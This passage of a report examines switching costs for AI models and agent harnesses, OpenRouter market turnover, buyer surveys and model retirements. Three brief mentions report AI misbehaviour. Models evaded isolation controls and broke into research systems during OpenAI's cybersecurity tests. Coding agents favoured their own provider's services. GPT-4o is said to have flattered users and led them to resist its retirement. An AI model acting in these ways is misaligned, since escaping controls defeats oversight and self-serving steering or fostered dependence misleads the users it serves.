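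That comparison makes the transfer look better than it was, because it covered only tasks that at least one of the two models had already solved, and the models' own skills had not been repaired. Across the full set of 100 tasks, models using their own repaired skills succeeded on only 28.1% and 37.5%. Still, the method helps with any later replacement, because a contract of this kind is a partial written specification of the work.

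### When a harness fits only one model

Two models can need very different harnesses for the same work. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes software that builds harnesses for agents that repair security flaws in programs. The software built harnesses for two of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models, which failed in opposite ways. The larger one repeated the same command 23 times per attempt on average, while the smaller one stopped early, usually with a patch that didn't work.

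The larger model's success rate rose from 45.5% to 77.7% after the software gave it a guard that interrupts repeated commands. The smaller model's rate rose from 4.8% to 40.8% after the software gave it a tool that rebuilds the program and tests the patch, and an instruction never to finish until the test passes. A loop guard does little for a model that stops too soon, so a harness that suits one of these models is unlikely to suit the other.

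However, fitting a harness to each model took little effort. The optimising software needed 190 practice attempts to build the larger model's harness and 525 to build the smaller one's. It worked for a total of 85 minutes on the larger model's harness. It was this quick because each attempt could be checked automatically by whether the program still crashed. A team whose agent drafts discharge letters has no such check and would have to pay people to judge the attempts.

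A model can also come to fit a harness through training. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reports that a trained agent's success rate fell when researchers moved it to a harness with new actions that made better results possible. After further training in the new harness, it became the best agent in the comparison. Providers and owners of open-weight models can train a model in their own harness this way, but most customers of hosted models cannot.

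A harness can become less effective even when only the model's settings change. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a harness tuned for GPT-5.4 at "high" reasoning effort, where it added 7.3 points. It added 2.3 points at the levels just below and above. It also helped three other models.

### What do these benchmarks leave out?

None of these experiments included an institution's permissions, audit trail or staff. Suppose a bank lets its agent send payment reminders without approval because, in two years, the agent's model has never sent one to a customer who was disputing the debt. If the bank switches models, it can copy that permission over in a second, but the new model doesn't yet have a record to justify it.

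Safety results have the same limitation, since they describe a model and harness together. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of cybersecurity tests in July 2026, in which its models got around isolation controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of third parties. In preliminary follow-up tests, OpenAI found that such behaviour could be more than 100 times rarer with a production harness and system prompt than with the research set-up. The size of that effect is specific to OpenAI's test, but if a harness can change behaviour that much, an institution that changes its model or harness should not assume that its old safety evidence still holds.

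Old logs remain a useful record of what happened if each entry identifies the model version and harness settings in use. Gertler and colleagues found relevant documentation duties in the EU's AI Act and in laws in Colorado and South Korea, but none that requires a common record of the harness. Old logs are a poor guide to what the new model will do, so staff who watch for unusual behaviour have to relearn what is usual. Staff who review an agent's work also learn where it tends to go wrong, and after a swap they may check the wrong places. None of these studies measured how long relearning takes.

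### Open standards make the connections cheaper

Shared formats now cover several parts of an agent besides its tool connections, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles. AGENTS.md, for example, is a file in which a software project keeps its standing instructions for agents. When the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

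On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had taken in Agent Skills and three other projects, bringing its total to ten. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different makers work together, has been a separate Linux Foundation project since June 2025. The Linux Foundation handles trademarks and other legal matters, while the original maintainers largely continue to run the technical work. The companies that sell the models therefore still have a large say in the standards that customers would use to switch away from them.

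An Agent Skill is a folder containing a short description, instructions and sometimes scripts. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that every major harness now supports the format. The harness shows the model each skill's name and description, and the model decides which skills to open. Harnesses differ in which folders they scan and how many descriptions fit in the model's context, so the same folder can work well in one harness and go unopened in another.

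Dong and colleagues summarise an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, which tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Skills chosen by people raised the average score by 16.6 points, but the gain varied widely between harnesses, and scores on 13 tasks were lower with skills than without.

A standard connection such as MCP also doesn't ensure that the model uses a tool well. In *Reinforcement Building*, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B kept corrupting files when it edited them with a common text-editing command. The optimising software gave it a different editing tool, of a kind that seemed to suit it better, though MCP could have carried either one. The model's success rate with the finished harness rose from 59.5% to 91.8%.

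### Hosted agents and code that favours the provider

Some providers run the whole agent for the customer and store its conversations and files. The customer can then export only what the provider allows, and the provider can close the platform, as OpenAI did with its Assistants API. However, Goyal and Ray point to features for importing and exporting memory in several products, including Claude. Their repair results suggest that buyers have reason to ask whether an export includes the original transcripts or only the notes.

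A coding agent can also create dependence through what it builds. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 kinds of programming task that needed an outside service, such as file storage or translation. Several companies offered a suitable service for each task. Ten of the models had ties to one of those companies, and the other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls. The study measured how much more often a model chose its own provider's services than the controls chose those same services.

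When the models simply answered a prompt, six of the ten showed a clear bias. The largest was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias grew when models worked as agents and built a ten-file project:

| Model | Bias when answering a prompt | Bias as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
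| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI, counted with Microsoft) | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |

An agent's early choice of supplier also affects its later choices. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up 90.3% of its choices in later files that had no technical need to match. Some of this is ordinary consistency, since programmers also like to stay with one supplier, but control models that started with the same supplier on the same task stayed with it less. Of the five models that Catal and colleagues could compare in this way, four stayed with their first supplier more than the controls did, by 30 to 47 points.

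A company that replaces Gemini with another model would still have a program full of Google services and would still pay Google for them. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias. Naming the service to use worked better, because the later files mostly used that service. So a buyer can avoid much of this dependence by choosing its services before the agent starts. Catal and colleagues didn't test Anthropic models or measure the cost of moving the finished programs, and their results can't show why the models choose some services over others.

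### Is lock-in moving from the model to the harness?

People who think agents are harder to move point to how much the harness affects results. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile software tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though with 50 tasks that means one success against six. Providers' harnesses also seem to suit their own models. *EvoX* (2026) compares six harnesses on six models. Anthropic's Claude Code did best with Claude Opus 5, at 74.8%, and OpenAI's Codex did best with GPT-6 Astra, at 80.2%.

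But a harness can matter a lot without locking anyone in. Xu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash in four existing harnesses and found that Claude Code was best for coding and office work and Codex for web tasks, so a customer can pair one company's model with another's harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that OpenCode, which is open source, was the best fit across the three models it compared. Elaborate harness tuning may also be becoming less valuable. According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), complex harnesses help weak models more than strong ones, and the gap between OpenCode and a minimal harness narrowed as Alibaba's Qwen models improved.

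The evidence suggests that agents are harder to move than simple applications, but only in some respects. Instructions, tools and skills mostly survive a change of model if the institution owns them and can test the result. Where success is easy to check, software can rebuild the rest in hours. Lasting dependence is more likely to come from hosted state, the services an agent has built into other programs, and permissions that rest on one model's record. Owning the harness helps with hosted state but does little for the other two.

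All these experiments replaced one language model with another that could read the same instructions. A guaranteed-safe component might not read ordinary language. Most of a harness would then be useless to it, but structured records, permission rules and contract-style skills could still carry over.

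## How often do buyers change models and providers?

How often buyers switch is another indication of their switching costs. A company can move to a newer version from the same provider, replace its provider, or add a second provider and keep the first, so a model version can lose share quickly even when few companies replace their provider. On OpenRouter, a gateway through which developers buy access to many providers' models, a leading model version loses half its share of revenue in about twelve weeks. In a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) of companies that build AI applications, only 11% had changed provider in the past year.

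### Model versions lose their market share within months

A model's weights do not wear out, so any loss in a version's value must come from changes in the market. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly versions lose value. They reconstructed OpenRouter's weekly sales, mostly from 437 archived copies of its public pages. Their data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They multiplied each version's tokens by its list price to estimate revenue, and took capability scores from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models.

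For their main result, Zhang and colleagues tracked the revenue share of 62 frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they arrived. They compared each version's share with its share at four weeks old, because customers take a few weeks to adopt a new model. The median version lost half of its four-week share in the next twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks, and 96% in a year.

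To find out who gained the lost share, the study looked at versions at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed, and assumed that they stayed as attractive to buyers as before. Under that assumption, if their combined share falls, the alternatives must have become more attractive, and the sales data show which alternatives grew. By this estimate, newer versions from rival developers took 84% of the average loss, the developer's own newer versions took 14%, and price changes explained almost none of it.

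The split between rivals and successors depends on a further assumption, that a new version draws buyers from all other versions in proportion to their shares. A company that already uses Claude may be more likely than others to choose the next Claude. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, the contribution of a developer's own newer versions rose to about a third of the decline. Rivals still contributed about four fifths. (The two add up to more than the whole because, in this variant, the old version would otherwise have gained some share.)

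This accounting doesn't track individual customers, so a rival's gain in share can come from new customers as well as from customers who switched from another provider.

### A falling share can hide steady revenue

A model version's share of revenue on OpenRouter can fall sharply even if its customers stay, because OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Suppose a version earns \$10 million, or 10% of a \$100 million market. A year later, the market is worth \$1.2 billion and the version earns \$9.6 million, or 0.8%. Its share has fallen by 92%, but its original customers may all have stayed while new customers chose newer models.

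The real figures are close to this example. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8% lower. Under a different definition of "frontier", it was 39% lower. OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers' total sales. If it had grown only as fast, the same loss of share would have cut a version's revenue by 67% to 78%.

Data from individual applications help to show whether a model version loses share because existing customers leave it or because new customers choose other models. OpenRouter publishes the ten models that each application uses most, and Zhang and colleagues collected archived copies of these pages for 277 applications. Within an application, a frontier version's share fell by about 5% a week, compared with about 7% across the platform. The true rate within applications is probably higher, because a version disappears from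 the page when it drops out of the top ten. Applications that relied on older versions also grew slightly faster than the rest, so shrinking applications do not explain the older versions' decline.

Even so, part of the change could come from growth in users. If a coding tool lets users choose a model and new users choose the newest one, the old model's share falls even if nobody stops using it. Developers of these applications can add models quickly, as a new frontier version typically entered an application's top ten one week after it reached OpenRouter.

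### Programmers move on faster than translators

The speed of turnover depends heavily on what people use the models for:

| Use | Share of OpenRouter's classified tokens | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share of that use |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
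| Translation | 0.9% | No measurable decline |

Zhang and colleagues explain most of these differences with a short formula. Let $\theta$ be buyers' sensitivity to capability, $g$ the yearly growth in the capability of the models on offer, and $s$ the version's own share. Then the version should lose share each week at a rate of about

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-s)\,g}{52}.$$

If one model is a standard deviation (across models) more capable than another and otherwise similar, it should have $e^{\theta}$ times the share, where $\theta$ depends on the task. For programming, $\theta$ is about 3, so the better model gets roughly 20 times as much use. For trivia, $\theta$ is about 0.5, so it gets less than twice as much. With capability growing by about one standard deviation a year, the formula predicts a loss of about 6% a week in programming and 1% in trivia. The measured losses were 8% and 2%.

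The formula fits the twelve uses well on average but fails for translation, where it predicts a loss of 3% a week. Zhang and colleagues think translators keep adopting a version for most of its first year, which hides any losses. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens and 0.2% of programming tokens.

Turnover is fastest where buyers gain most from a more capable model. Menlo Ventures likewise reports that its respondents switch for performance and rarely for price. A guaranteed-safe component might be only as capable as the model it replaced, or less so. How quickly programmers adopt more capable models is therefore weak evidence that a hospital would adopt a safer one.

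### OpenRouter attracts buyers who can leave

OpenRouter customers can switch providers without opening a new account. Zhang and colleagues describe its buyers as developers who want that option, and note that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's token use. In the paper's account-level data, 70% of users buy from at least two providers, and the average account uses more than five models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that the traffic comes disproportionately from programming and from apps where the model plays a character.

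The use of open-weight models also suggests that OpenRouter's buyers are unusual. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that these models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. In Menlo's survey that summer, open-weight models accounted for 13% of companies' AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier. Aubakirova and colleagues work for OpenRouter and for a16z, a venture capital firm.

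Chinese developers made many of the open-weight models that gained ground on OpenRouter. Their share of its weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. The shift away from the big American companies then accelerated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates weekly traffic for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI combined:

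| Week beginning | Four US companies' tokens | All tokens | Four companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 trillion | 0.53 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 trillion | 7.49 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 trillion | 58.00 trillion | 23% |

Chinese models presumably account for much of the last change, although these estimates group them with all other developers' models. The four companies' combined traffic nearly tripled in the same six months, but most of the new traffic went to other developers.

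Token counts also give cheap models more weight than revenue does. Anthropic earned more revenue on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues studied, even though customers kept abandoning individual versions of its models. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought in more than 80% of the platform's paid revenue. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its successor.

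### Most companies upgrade without changing provider

In June and July 2025, Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies that build AI applications. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider, 23% had kept the same model, and 11% had switched provider. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%.

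The 11% is 16 or 17 people. Even if the survey sample were random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. Menlo also invests in Anthropic and OpenRouter, and a finding that customers rarely leave is good for an investor in a model developer.

A second survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), covers 100 executives at large companies. It comes from a16z, which invests in OpenAI. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were using one of its most advanced models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, in production. Only 46% of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2, and many still ran older models that they had adopted early and that "work well enough". Wang and colleagues conclude that switching costs are rising. But companies that are satisfied with an old model may be keeping it because they have little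 to gain from a new one, not because they are locked in.

Each investor's survey ranks first a company that the investor has backed. In a16z's survey, OpenAI received about 56% of companies' spending on models. According to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026), Menlo's December 2025 report gave Anthropic 40% and OpenAI 27%. Some of the gap arises because a16z left out start-ups, including the AI coding companies that buy a lot from Anthropic. Neither survey is a reliable guide to who leads the market.

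Market shares can also change quickly when few customers leave, as they did on OpenRouter. Menlo estimates that spending on model APIs rose from \$3.5 billion in its November 2024 report to \$8.4 billion in July 2025. A provider that started with half of that market and had level sales would have seen its share fall to 21% without losing any customers.

### Many companies add a second provider

Payment records are better evidence than surveys because they don't rely on executives' memories or opinions. Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, publishes figures on which AI companies its customers pay. Its data cover more than 50,000 US businesses, according to VentureBeat (2026).

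Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* concluded that Anthropic was growing in January 2026 mostly because OpenAI's customers were adding it. Both companies were losing about 4% of their business customers a month, so there was no sign that customers were leaving OpenAI unusually fast. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and the share of all businesses paying both had risen from 8% to 16% in a year. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about large companies, but it relies on the investors' surveys and adds no new data on switching.

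The pattern had changed by April. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, and that 52% of those paying either company paid both. Together with the January figures, these numbers imply the following split:

| Businesses paying | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | 20% | 9% to 10% |
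| Both | 16% | 23% |
| Anthropic only | 3% to 4% | 12% |

The group of businesses paying only OpenAI roughly halved in three months. Many of them probably added Anthropic, but the Anthropic-only group also grew, which suggests that some businesses replaced OpenAI with Anthropic or chose Anthropic as their first provider. The totals don't show how many businesses did each. Ramp also says that 43% of Anthropic's customers "switched" from another vendor, but doesn't explain whether this includes businesses that kept their old vendor.

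A cancellation rate of 4% a month would add up to about 39% a year if it stayed constant, far more than Menlo's 11%. But Ramp's figure includes businesses that stop paying for AI entirely, and it covers staff chatbot subscriptions, which are easier to cancel than a model built into an application is to replace. The Decoder points out that Ramp's records show which providers a business pays, not how much it uses them. A company that has moved nearly all its work to Claude but kept a few ChatGPT subscriptions still counts as a customer of both. Axios notes that Ramp's customers are also more enthusiastic about new technology than most businesses.

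These distinctions resolve most of the conflict between OpenRouter's rapid turnover and Menlo's 11%. If a company upgrades from one Claude model to the next, or keeps Claude but sends its new work to a Chinese model, the original Claude model's market share falls. Menlo would not count the company as having changed provider in either case.

### Is a second provider a spare?

In a16z's survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier, although that includes models they were only testing. Wang and colleagues found that companies tend to use different models for different work, with OpenAI strong in chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic in software development and data analysis. A company with several providers may therefore still be exposed if one of them fails or raises its prices.

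Few companies seem to have chosen several AI vendors as a way to reduce risk. IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports that about 73% of organisations used at least two AI vendors, based on a survey of 1,000 executives between February and April 2026. Deliberately using several vendors to reduce risk came last in IBM's analysis of the reasons. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that, in the same study, 69% cited separate decisions by business units, 69% geographic needs, and 57% old systems.

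Most of the same executives did not expect their other vendors to take over in an emergency, and 81% thought a seven-day outage at their main vendor would have a severe or critical effect. A bank whose programmers use Claude and whose call centre uses GPT has two providers, but it may never have tested either model on the tasks it uses the other for.

Having a second provider still makes a later switch easier. The company already has a contract with that provider, has probably finished a security review, and employs people who know the model. But it would have to test the model on each application it wants to move.

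### Executives expect switching to be easy or hard, depending on the survey

Surveys differ widely on how hard buyers expect switching to be. Zapier, which sells automation software, polled 542 US executives and decision-makers, and 89% believed they could change AI vendor within four weeks (Flanigan, 2026, *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt*). In IBM's survey, 71% said switching their main vendor or model would be difficult, and 56% said moving core AI systems to another vendor would take at least six months.

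The answers of those who had tried are closer together:

| | Zapier | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Executives who had attempted a migration (66% of the sample) | Executives who had switched or tried to in the past two years |
| Result | 58% said it failed or took much more effort than expected | 75% said it was difficult |

Both companies sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Zapier's software connects applications to interchangeable models, and IBM sells systems that give companies more control over where their AI runs. Neither survey defines difficulty precisely, and Zapier groups outright failures with migrations that succeeded but took much more effort than expected. Still, Zapier's respondents as a whole were much more optimistic about migrating than the experience of those who had tried it would justify. This fits the engineering evidence that people notice the code change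 and underestimate the testing.

The surveys also asked about more than changing models. IBM's six-month figure is for whole systems and applications, and its respondents attributed the difficulty to moving data, revalidating models, meeting compliance rules and technical lock-in. When asked only about replacing a core model, 57% expected to need a complete rebuild or major work to separate the model from the rest of the system. That share seems high given how little code has to change in simple applications, but it is plausible for systems whose builders never planned to replace the model.

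### Gateways built for switching

Some companies have planned for changes of model and provider. Sri Lanka Telecom told IBM's researchers that cloud providers' frequent changes to models and services kept forcing it to rework its software. It built a gateway, a layer of software that passes requests from its applications to the models, so it can now change the model or provider with little effect on the applications. Volkswagen Group UK also deliberately keeps its choice of model open, though it accepts long relationships with the suppliers of its applications.

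A gateway makes it easier to change the code when switching models and gives the company one place to record and control its use of AI, but the company still has to test the new model. A company with a gateway may also keep the same models for a long time. On OpenRouter, frontier versions lost about 3% of their share a week inside applications that are gateways, and about 9% inside coding tools. The comparison is rough because the sample included only eight gateways.

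A gateway also doesn't help much when the model comes inside another product. Google includes its Gemini models in its Workspace office software, and Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into its own. Ramp argues that these companies have the lock-in that specialised AI companies lack, because customers already depend on the surrounding software. In a16z's survey, 65% of companies preferred AI products from their existing suppliers when available, partly because those products fit existing systems and are simpler to buy. Regulators have similar concerns about the cloud services many companies use to access models. According to CIO Dive, the European Commission said in June 2026 that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses appear to benefit from lock-in and high switching costs.

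## What happens when a provider retires a model?

Buyers do not always choose when to change models. Once a provider retires a version, an application that still requests it usually gets an error.

### How much notice do customers get?

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and three months for image models and specialised variants such as those tuned for coding. It may retire preview (early-release) models with about two weeks' notice, and can retire any model faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice under its *Model deprecations* policy, and does not expect to retire any active Claude model within a year of its release.

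Google's dates have been less firm. In December 2025, its *Gemini deprecations* listed June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google removed those dates in August 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. In September, Google limited the 2.5 models to existing users but said they were "not deprecated". On 2 November, it deprecated Pro and Flash, effective 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

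| Model | Released | Retirement announced | End of service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days |

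GPT-4.1 was generally available, so its three months' notice appears to be half of what OpenAI promises in its policy. Gemini 4 Argon will have lasted nine weeks, although Google released it as a finished product, not a preview. Google gave users of the Gemini 3 Pro preview 11 days' notice. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer pointed out that Google's minimum notice for previews was two weeks. Another said the replacement was much worse at writing scenarios, especially humour.

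Retirement dates can also depend on where a customer buys the model. Amazon's cloud service sets its own dates for Claude, and Anthropic advises cloud customers to check the dates themselves rather than rely on an email. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google customer asked why one Google platform listed no shutdown date for that model while another listed 20 October 2026.

### When another model answers instead

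Google now often reroutes requests for a retired model to its successor. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash and been billed at the Flash price. This prevents many outages, but some applications will still fail because the newer model rejects settings that the older one accepted.

Rerouting also removes the warning that an error would have given. Suppose a hospital has approved a summarising tool that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the switch, the tool still produces summaries with no change to the hospital's code, but they come from a model the hospital may never have tested. If the hospital's logs record only the model name the application requested, they will contain the wrong name.

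### Most developers migrate after the deadline

Kim measured what developers do when a provider retires a model. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for commits (saved code changes) whose messages mentioned a retired model or interface and a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects.

Kim then matched the commits to the retirement dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published. Software discarded commits that moved an application to the retired model instead of away from it. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already been shut down.

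Two people independently labelled a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were real migrations. Many of the others updated documentation or a list of models. These false matches were more common before shutdown, so the raw count, in which 72% of commits came after the shutdown date, understated the share of migrations that were late. After correcting for them, Kim estimated that 82% of migrations were late, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

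Some applications migrate late without having broken. Of the real late migrations in the sample, 40% repaired something in production, 45% were planned changes whose messages mentioned no fault, and 14% tidied up lists of models. If those shares hold in general, about a third of all migrations repaired a failure that someone had noticed. Some of the other applications may have been out of use, or their developers may not have described the problem.

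Only 27% of late fixes arrived within a month of shutdown, and 55% within three months. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones. Kim found 85 projects that went through at least two retirements. They were late 73% of the time at both the first retirement and later ones, but the median fix came sooner at later retirements, 22 days after shutdown instead of 45.

### Does longer notice help?

About 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, against 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Anthropic gave the shortest notice in most of the cases that Kim could compare, but the results for individual retirements vary widely:

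| Retired model or interface | Notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 183 days | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 days | 13% to 14% |

Kim fitted a statistical model to the individual commits, in which

$$\text{odds of migrating late} \propto (\text{days of notice})^{-1.36}.$$

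With twice the notice, a developer's odds of being late are therefore about 60% lower. If 80% of developers are late with 60 days' notice, the formula predicts that 61% will be late with 120 days and 38% with 240.

Across 13 retirements, longer notice was associated with less lateness (rank correlation −0.53), but much of the evidence for this comes from one case, the Assistants API. This was OpenAI's interface for building agents whose conversations OpenAI stored, and it closed on 26 August 2026. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements that Kim lists, the correlation weakens to about −0.3 without the Assistants API. Developers leaving that interface had to rewrite code instead of replacing a model name, which may have made them plan earlier.

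The 13% is probably also too low, because Kim's data end about a month after the interface closed. If late fixes arrived at the usual pace, only 27% of them would have appeared by then, and the final share would be about 36%. That is still far below 89%, so a year's firm notice probably helps, though by less than the gap between 13% and 89% suggests.

Developers seem to feel less urgency to migrate when the provider may move the shutdown date. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. From February to July, developers made 23 to 29 migration commits a week, with no rush at either date. By contrast, in the week after three of Anthropic's retirements, migration commits rose to 25 times their earlier weekly level.

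### How a failure can stay hidden

Programmers often write code that catches errors so that one failed request does not crash the application. When a provider retires a model, the API returns an error, this code catches it, and the application continues with a substitute for the model's output. The substitute might be an apology, an empty result or an invented example. One application for identifying dog breeds identified every dog as a golden retriever.

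The two labellers found silent failures of this kind in 14 of 180 real migrations, or about 8%. The true rate could be higher, since an unnoticed failure does not lead to a commit. A wrong breed is harmless, but an insurance claim screening system with the same design could report for weeks that it had found nothing suspicious. Kim recommends that applications report these errors visibly, and that developers automatically check the model names in their code against providers' retirement dates.

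OpenAI has made such a check easier by letting software look up a model's shutdown date through the API. An email warning can easily miss the people who maintain the application, for instance when a contractor opened the account. Several developers in Kim's data learned of a retirement from the error it caused.

### How large are the changes?

The number of lines that developers had to add depended on how much they had built around the model:

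| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tool user | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning trains a model further on the customer's own examples, and that training does not carry over to a new base model. The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 commits. In the hand-checked sample, the three more complex types each needed between 224 and 411 lines.

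In 94% of migrations, developers edited source code, not only settings or documentation. Kim concludes that they had hard-coded the model's name, or written it into the program itself. In 26% of migrations, they had to change the name in three or more files.

Only 3% of migrations were in projects that already had an abstraction layer, such as a gateway, between the application and its models. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller, but the medians do not clearly support this. The median fix added 20 lines in four files in projects that already had a layer, and 8 lines in two files in projects without one. Projects with a layer may need larger fixes because they are larger and more complex. Their fixes were still much smaller than those in projects that added a layer during the migration, which needed 164 lines.

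The layer did not make developers more likely to migrate on time, since 70% of these migrations still came after shutdown. Even with a layer, somebody has to notice the announcement, choose a replacement and find time to test it.

Retirement forced developers to give up a model version, but few left the provider. Among commits that named the new model, 8% moved to another provider and 16% added a second one alongside the first. Most of the rest moved to a newer model from the same company. The 8% is close to the 11% of companies in Menlo's survey that had changed provider in a year.

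All of Kim's evidence comes from public code. Banks and hospitals keep most of their code private, and they may have support contracts and staff who follow retirement dates. Verint, for example, compared eleven candidates to replace Claude 3 Haiku while planning for its retirement. But institutions may also face slower approvals than hobbyists. The 82% is therefore a poor estimate for institutions. Kim also misses developers who changed models without naming the old one in the commit message, and those who abandoned a broken application and never fixed it. The search tool also capped the number of results, so the data for some of the busiest months is incomplete.

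### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and abruptly removed GPT-4o, its 2024 model, from ChatGPT. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work, and some preferred the old model's warmth, according to OpenAI (2026). Nairametrics (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice of any later retirement. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business customers could keep using it inside custom assistants until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

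OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The share was higher among users who could still choose the model, because the 0.1% figure also counts people with free accounts, who could not. One user wrote that any model can say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". The campaign group #keep4o (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking its promise about advance notice.

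Others thought this attachment was a reason to retire the model. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that training on human feedback had made GPT-4o prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the model had led its users to resist its removal. When OpenAI first removed the model, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that a chatbot should be careful with personal advice, but that someone who already relies on it could suffer from losing it without warning.

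In its January announcement, however, OpenAI cited low use and better successors, and it kept serving versions of GPT-4o through the API. Even if GPT-4o was harmful enough to withdraw, 15 days is hardly ample notice. The episode also shows that users can become attached to a version, which engineering estimates of switching costs would not include.

### OpenAI's mass shutdown in October 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI emailed developers a list of models that it would shut down on 23 July and 23 October. Kim calls it the largest such notice to date. The October group included GPT-3.5 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4, and the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. *Deprecation notice* reproduces the email on OpenAI's forum, where developers soon found mistakes in the list. One of the listed models had already been shut down in March, and OpenAI had to correct the list because it wrongly included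 a model used for search.

Owners of fine-tuned models had the most to lose. OpenAI had shut down some earlier base models but kept their fine-tuned versions running, in one case for two years. This time it planned to shut down the fine-tuned versions too, and one developer complained of having "spent disproportionate amounts of time" on them. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training there, so many will have to rely on prompts or move the training elsewhere.

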